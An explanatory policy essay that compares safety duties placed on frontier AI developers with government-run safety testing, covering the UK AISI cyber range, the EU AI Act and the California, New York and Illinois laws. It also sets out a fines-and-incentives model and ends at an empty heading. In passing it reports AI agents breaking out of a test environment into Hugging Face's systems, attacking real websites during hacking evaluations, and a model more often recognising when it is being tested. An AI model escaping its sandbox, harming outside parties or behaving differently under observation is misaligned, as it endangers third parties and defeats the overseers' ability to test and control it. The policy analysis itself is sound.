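# Safety duties on AI developers compared with government-bought safety capacity

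## The two models and the questions that separate them

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and some governments run their own tests. This work requires specialist staff, secure facilities, computing power and access to unreleased models. A government that wants more of it can pass a law requiring companies to do it or pay for it, and fine those that fail. Alternatively, the government can do the work itself, with public staff or contractors. Governments have long faced the same choice in other industries, including electricity, oil storage and airport security.

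Safety capacity means the people, facilities, methods and access needed to test AI systems, audit developers, reduce risks and respond to incidents. A developer obligation is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, on the company that builds a model to do, buy or prove safety work. Under government procurement, the government secures safety capacity itself, by contracting with outside suppliers or funding a public body. "Procurement" here means buying safety work. In AI policy it can also mean buying AI products, as when *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes priority in federal purchasing for firms that lead on safety.

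The companies discussed here are mostly frontier developers, meaning the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model's capabilities and safeguards. An auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company follows its own rules and the law.

### One test, two ways to get it done

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest hacking test so far, which runs on a cyber range, an imitation company network that testers can attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ,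 helped review the design. The builders left no deliberate way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows domains, and its one objective is to gain administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached that objective in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

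The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No human defenders watched the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The government can therefore learn a good deal from the result about what these models can do to a small, unattended network, but much less about what a customer could do with the product on sale. OpenAI made a similar point in its reply, saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company launched the model with tighter safeguards. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported the reply in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

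In this example of government procurement, a public body used taxpayers' money to decide what to measure, bring in outside help, run the test and publish the results.

OpenAI had also examined GPT-6.2 Astra, and its safety report of 17 November, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the company's own cyber evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the conclusion that the model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. To make such testing a developer obligation, a legislature would have to require it, empower a regulator to check it, and penalize companies that skip it or misreport the results. A company could still choose whether its own staff or a hired evaluator ran the tests. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers according to the computing power behind a model, as Kierans,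 Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*.

In practice, the two models already overlap. AISI's value depends largely on access to models before launch, and it relies on developers for that access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in turn, lists evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, alongside the company's own.

### Five questions inside one dispute

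People who argue for either model usually have in mind a package of at least five decisions, but a government can make each decision separately.

One question is who the law holds answerable if the safety work is not done. That party is the duty holder, and some schemes have none. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that stays out of it breaks no rule.

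Who does the work can differ from one stage to the next. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divided the work into three stages (developing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it) and looked at who does each in nine regulated fields in the United States. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

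Even when a private evaluator does all the work, someone must still choose the evaluator. The developer can choose one, or a public body can choose one and bill the developer.

The cost of safety work can fall on taxpayers, the developer, the developer's customers, or the whole industry through a levy, which is a compulsory charge that funds a stated purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and examines who should pay for the computing power that safety research uses, and when. It compares schemes in which customers fund that computing power with schemes that also cut into the developer's research. In its worked example, customer-funded safety work done early came within one percentage point of the best rule tested. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the exercise shows that a government can decide who pays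 before it decides who does the testing.

The last question is what happens if nobody does the work. Under an obligation, a regulator can fine the company or hold up the release. Under procurement, the work goes undone until the government arranges for it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a limited example. In 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. The pause was a sensible precaution, and a fine would have served no purpose. Still, a country that relied on AISI alone would have had no second party with a duty to carry on.

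| Question | Developer obligation | Government procurement | One possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | The developer | The government | The developer |
| Who does the work? | The developer, or an evaluator it hires | A public body or its contractor | A public body |
| Who chooses the provider? | The developer | The government | The government |
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers | All frontier developers, through a levy |
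| What if the work is not done? | A fine or a delayed release | The gap stays until the government fills it | The developer may not release the model |

Under the mixture in the last column, if the public body is late in testing a model, the developer cannot release it, through no fault of its own. The law would therefore need to set a deadline for the public body too.

Other published proposals also combine the two models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It also recommends that governments fund the auditors and evaluators who help write and review them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making developers buy a government indemnity at a price that rises with the risk they create. The fees would help fund shared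 safety research, and public money would top up the projects that developers chose to support. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) recommends holding developers legally accountable for foreseeable and preventable harm caused by their models, and calls on governments to build their own capacity to deal with exceptionally capable systems.

### Three ideas from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the idea to AI safety. A company that neglects safety will lose sales if its customers care about safety and can judge it. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the developer, the hospital's losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. The developer will therefore tend to spend less on preventing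 such harm than the harm would justify. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that some of these costs could exceed what the developer could afford to pay in compensation.

The externality is a reason for a government to step in, but not a reason to choose one model over the other. A fine, a fee or a tax can each put the cost back on the developer, and a tax can also pay for public testers.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Knowledge is the standard example, and that includes published test methods. As Arbel describes it, an AI company that works out a new safety technique bears the cost, while its competitors can copy the result for free. His historical case is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its rivals use. Three years earlier, Ford had offered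 seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no competitive edge. Volvo's reputation did benefit, so a company may sometimes find it worthwhile to give a safety technique away, though it would be rash to count on that.

Zero Energy is only partly a public good, since whoever runs a cyber range can decide whose models go on it. But it has the cost structure of one. Nearly all the effort went into building the range, and each additional run costs a few hundred dollars. If every frontier developer built its own, each would repeat the five months of work, although separate ranges might also catch weaknesses that a single design would miss. The range is also losing value quickly. AISI planned to use it for months, but two models solved it on first use. A test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous, so whoever supplies such tests has to keep building new ones.

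The information gap is the difference between what a company and its regulator know about the company's product. A developer's staff know how they trained a model, which safeguards failed along the way and what they chose not to test. Kierans and colleagues describe frontier developers' practices as highly opaque, which leaves safety claims to be checked largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators they hire. The gap can support arguments for or against placing the duty on developers, because they have the knowledge to carry it out but also the best opportunity to hide a bad result.

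The developer's knowledge has limits of its own. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and escape notice, so that a developer may not know everything it has to guard against. The GPT-6.2 system card bears them out to some degree. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was in a test. If a model behaves differently under test, the company that built it can misjudge it as well. (OpenAI did publish the finding, which counts for something in any argument about whether developers report bad news.)

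### The opening case for each side

The first argument for developer obligations is that AI risk is an externality. The companies create the risk and earn the revenue, so they should carry the cost. Making a company pay for testing and repairs also gives it a reason to build models that need less of both, which a free public testing service would not. The second argument is that developers are better placed to know about the risks. Kierans and colleagues stress that risks arise during development and not just at release. The developer's engineers are there from the first day of training, while an outside tester may see the model only near the end.

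Supporters of obligations can also cite Arbel's account of OpenAI, which publicly pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to its safety team, but the team ended up with 1 or 2 percent. To them, this shows that a commitment without a penalty is unreliable. Arbel instead argues for tax credits, partly because he sees little appetite in Washington for mandates. A duty on developers also doesn't have to leave them to evaluate their own models. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to scrutinise models, and they consider several options, including a supervisory authority with the power to punish companies that fall short.

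The first argument for procurement is independence. An evaluator that wants a developer's next contract has a motive to be lenient, and Stein and colleagues list this as the typical weakness of auditors chosen by the company they audit. A public tester doesn't depend on the developer for contracts. It can also use one facility to test many companies' models, and AISI expects to test models from other developers.

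Public bodies also have the security clearances that some tests may require. A realistic test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may draw on classified knowledge of how real attackers operate, and its results may amount to instructions for an attack. Partly for this reason, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that involve looking inside a model or having more access than ordinary users. They would leave more of the checks on company governance and security to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes who does the audits in nine fields but does not measure whose audits work better, so the recommendation rests on analogy and on theory about what makes an auditor effective.

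Finally, some useful work has no obvious private buyer. AISI estimates that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to six months. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, used that estimate to warn British organisations that abilities like Astra's will probably reach open models during 2027. Every organisation with a network to defend can use that warning, but it is hard to name an AI company that would have paid for it.

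Procurement, however, might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, according to what Stein and colleagues call a rough estimate. They expect public bodies to need private help if the number of audits grows large, and would pay for this work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

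## What current and proposed AI laws require developers to do

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. A law can require a company to publish a document, report to an authority, test its model or pay an outside auditor. It can also require a result, such as a model that gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Most of the duties in these four laws are to publish or report, and none of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

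### Which companies and models the laws cover

All four laws sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A company can estimate that number before training starts, when it can't yet know what the finished model will be able to do. The EU applies basic documentation and copyright duties from 10^23 operations and safety duties from 10^25, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies). The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as risky enough for the safety duties. The three states start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and count later fine-tuning along with the original training run.

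The states call a company that trains a model above the threshold a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties.

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The count of three is probably too low because it includes no models from Anthropic or Google and none released in 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the states' threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

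### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

A company whose model falls into the top tier of the EU AI Act must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act is the only one of the four laws that directly requires testing, though the company's own staff may do it.

CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, whose signatories commit to specific measures. They must bring in outside evaluators unless their model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough, or they can't find adequate experts. Industry objected that even this reduced requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

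Under the exception for missing experts, a company may be excused from hiring evaluators while qualified ones are scarce, and an excused company does nothing to pay for new ones. If a government trained or funded evaluators, companies would find the exception harder to use.

Under the code, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must also consider societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws do not cover.

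### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

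A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The legislature largely let the company decide what its approach to each matter would be.

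Because a developer must follow its own framework, the law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. A company that never made the promise would face no such claim. Under this law, OpenAI's unkept pledge of computing power for its safety team would have been enforceable only if the company had written it into a framework. A developer can also lower its standards if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

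Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra, can serve as the report.

Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This requirement partly addresses Kierans and colleagues' concern about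 risks before release.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but isn't subject to this penalty. New York and Illinois drafted their main penalty clauses the same way.

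### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained when she signed the first version in December 2025 that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on SB 53. CSIS reports that an early version of the bill had also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

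The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's duties almost word for word but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define that word, so its deadline is easier to stretch. New York also leaves out California's whistleblower protections.

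The Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the law. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this licence-like requirement doesn't make the company show that its model is safe.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the department has broad powers to make rules. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to specify what a good framework contains. New York also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten matters, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches them. The new office may be able to reject a vague framework under that wording, but it hasn't yet had the chance to try.

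### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act copies California's requirements for a framework and a transparency report, adopts the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and makes Illinois the first state to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

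The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version of the bill that precedes signature, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

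The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or decide whether the framework is adequate. A developer that carefully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It is less clear whether the state will see the full report. Under the engrossed text, the emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier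 AI Governance* describes both as receiving the full report.

Companies must file ownership and contact details from January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in January 2028. National Law Review gives January 2028 for incident reports too, but the engrossed text sets no separate date for them, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists January 2027 as the effective date for the Act as a whole. Companies would therefore be wise to prepare to report incidents from January 2027.

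| Duty on the largest developers | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A safety framework, possibly redacted (code signatories) | A framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Report incidents | In 2 to 15 days, by type of harm (code signatories) | In 15 days | In 72 hours | In 72 hours |
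| Test the model | Yes, with own staff or outsiders | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
| Buy an outside check | A model evaluation, with two exceptions (code signatories) | No, but disclose any use of evaluators | No, but disclose any use of evaluators | A yearly audit of compliance |
| Reach a safety result | Reduce risks, with broadly worded duties | No | No | No |

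### What the duties leave out

If a large developer finds that a model has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, California's SB 53 requires it to summarise the finding when it releases the model and to apply the safeguards its framework prescribes. The state sets no threshold itself, and no official has to approve the release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

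The state laws also don't specify how much safety work is enough. A company's framework can call for a hundred specialists and months of testing, or for a small team and a week. The laws don't require companies to share test methods or contribute to facilities that others could use, so the duties do little to supply the public goods described earlier.

In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) recounts. The three states' incident rules would not necessarily require a report of such an attack, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, as does a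 model's deception of its own developer if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

On a literal reading, an agent could break into another company's network and do $50 million of damage without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer in that way. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would have to tell the state only if someone was hurt. The EU code counts serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property as reportable incidents, so it may well cover both cases.

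### Bills and proposals

Bipartisan bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, they would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Requiring developers to evaluate every model before release would make testing a duty in its own right, whereas the state laws mostly enforce a company's own promises. Tam, writing after the White House and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord in September 2026, reported that none of the bills had become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

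CSIS describes a Massachusetts bill (S. 2630) that closely follows SB 53 and a Michigan bill (H.B. 4668) that would go further. The Michigan bill would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would also replace the compute threshold with one based on spending, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over twelve months. CSIS thinks the aim is to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million. Both bills were at an early stage in June 2026, and they too will lapse if the legislatures don't pass them before their two-year terms end.

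Michigan's audit duty may not survive. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped its equivalent. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which address who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to buy an audit. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and what counts as an adequate audit.

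CSIS also included a company proposal in its comparison, Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, because Anthropic offered it as a model for legislators at any level of government. The framework covers only the largest developers and centres on disclosure. CSIS was surprised that it doesn't mention securing model weights, which every other framework in the comparison addresses in some form.

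The main dispute over a federal law is whether it should add to the state duties or replace them. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override state AI laws. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in a November 2025 paper that it would not, because California has no systematic way to check compliance. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, because it would end Illinois's audit requirement.

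### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's applied to developers during 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers written when the law was new, notes that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website. In February Wiener said it was too soon to judge whether the law worked.

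By November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The study treats several basic matters as choices California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, and public bodies are relied on to verify what the companies claim.

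If the state hasn't settled how detailed a framework must be, it will struggle to prove that a thin one breaks the law. The Carnegie team also wants California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, a concern that fits the narrow definitions described above. One of the study's writers has since joined California's emergency office, the regulator, and another has joined Anthropic, a regulated developer.

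The public can see little of what happens under the law. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from California's public records act. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but aggregated and without names. New York's first report is due in January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. Outsiders will therefore learn how many incidents companies reported, but probably not which company had them or whether it responded well.

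OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the requirements of all three states, on the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed SB 315. It also endorsed the Illinois bill, though it had earlier raised concerns about SB 53. The framework shows that a large developer will reorganise its paperwork around state law, sometimes before it has to, but not that the company tests its models any more thoroughly than before.

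In New York, the new office will be able to act against a company that fails to file its disclosure statement or pay its share, while the attorney general will have to bring a civil case over a missing framework, a false statement or an unreported incident. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under these laws.

### Objections to the duties, and the replies

Critics argue that such laws lead companies to file the right documents and carry on as before. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers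 and the attorney general's suspicions to learn of a breach.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already writing and publishing frameworks voluntarily, which gives this objection some support. That practice had not produced uniformly good testing. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A law that requires companies to write down what they do may do little to change testing at the other four.

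Defenders reply that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed technical rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. "Disclosure of intent" also understates SB 53, since a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework or misstating its compliance. Illinois's audit should make that threat more credible because an auditor will check compliance. This answers the complaint that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, but it doesn't address companies that promise too little.

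The complaint that state rules conflict is weaker at present. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois Act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that those two states require as identical. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois Act as an addition to an emerging patchwork, but one framework can probably serve all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. Each state also lets companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one is created and the state recognises it.

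The state laws still differ in Illinois's audits, New York's filings and any rules the New York office writes. US and EU rules differ more, because the EU's cover smaller models and more kinds of risk.

The thresholds exempt nearly all smaller firms. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the three state laws unless it does enough further training to exceed 10^26 operations itself. It may still face new contract terms or questions from customers. More firms will exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

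The exemption could leave out models that later become dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. AISI's estimate of how closely open models follow the best closed ones makes this concern more pressing. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to cover smaller developers.

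## When a penalty changes what a company does

A company that weighs only money obeys a safety law when obeying costs less than the penalty it can expect for disobeying. If C is the cost of complying, F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it, the company complies when

C < p × F

Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and the fine for skipping it is $30 million. The company will run the test only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above one in three.

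The cost of complying, C, includes delay as well as the testers' pay. A run on AISI's cyber range costs a few hundred dollars, but a developer that holds back a finished model for a month of testing may lose a month of sales to a competitor. For companies racing each other, delay is probably the largest part of C.

A company is fined only if someone notices the breach, the attorney general hears about it and decides to sue, and a court agrees. If each of these four steps is 80 percent likely, the chance of a fine, p, is only 41 percent.

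A legislature can raise F by changing a number in a statute, but raising p takes staff, expertise and access to the company. New York took a step towards raising p on 17 November 2026, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also lend technical expertise to other investigations, and James's office has encouraged AI employees to submit complaints. The RAISE Act itself gives those employees no whistleblower protection.

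Access may be harder to get than staff. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). If investigators can't establish what happened in an incident that made headlines, a company may reasonably expect to get away with a less publicized breach.

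### Costs beyond the fine

A company that breaks the law can also lose its reputation or its market, and its executives can face penalties of their own. Each has its own probability, so the condition becomes

C < pF + qR + sL + tM

where R is the damage to reputation, L is the personal liability of executives, M is the loss of market access, and q, s and t are the chances of each.

A breach can damage a company's reputation without a court case. Journalists or former employees may expose a breach that no regulator could prove, which makes q larger than p. But R is large only if customers care about the breach, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers.

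Personal liability differs from the other terms because it falls on the people who make the decision. The company pays a fine, so an executive whose bonus depends on a launch may think it worth risking. The same executive will probably be more careful about signing a false statement if they are personally liable for it. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 takes this approach by requiring a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

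A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and that companies could lose the federal charter the bill would require. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, prosecutors might seek long prison sentences only in the clearest cases, which would keep s small however large L became.

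Loss of market access has one practical advantage over a fine, which is that nobody has to work out the right amount. A company that can't sell its model loses whatever the model would have earned, so the penalty grows with the business. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state, and let the state's new AI office limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research. U.S. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill with a similar power to keep unsafe models off the market. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.

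New York's rule that large developers must register before operating in the state is a milder version. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. A regulator may also be reluctant to use any such power, because banning a popular model also hurts the businesses that rely on it. A company that expects this reluctance will treat t as small.

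### How large the fines are

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Bill, introduced in October 2026 |
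| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also penalises large frontier developers by the violation, and not by the day or as a share of revenue.

New York's fines were originally set to be ten times higher. The first version of the RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the replacement cut both figures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act 2.0 would raise fines above the original amounts for any violation that lasted longer than ten days. But it is far from becoming law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January if the legislature doesn't pass it before the current term ends.

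How a state counts violations can matter as much as the size of the fine. The RAISE Act's penalty clause, as published by the New York State Senate, ties the fine to the severity of the violation but leaves unclear whether a company that skips three promised tests on one model has committed one violation or three. California's cap is ambiguous in the same way. If a state counted each skipped test separately, a company could owe much more than $1 million even under a $1 million cap.

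In the EU, the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3 percent of turnover is higher.

### A worked example

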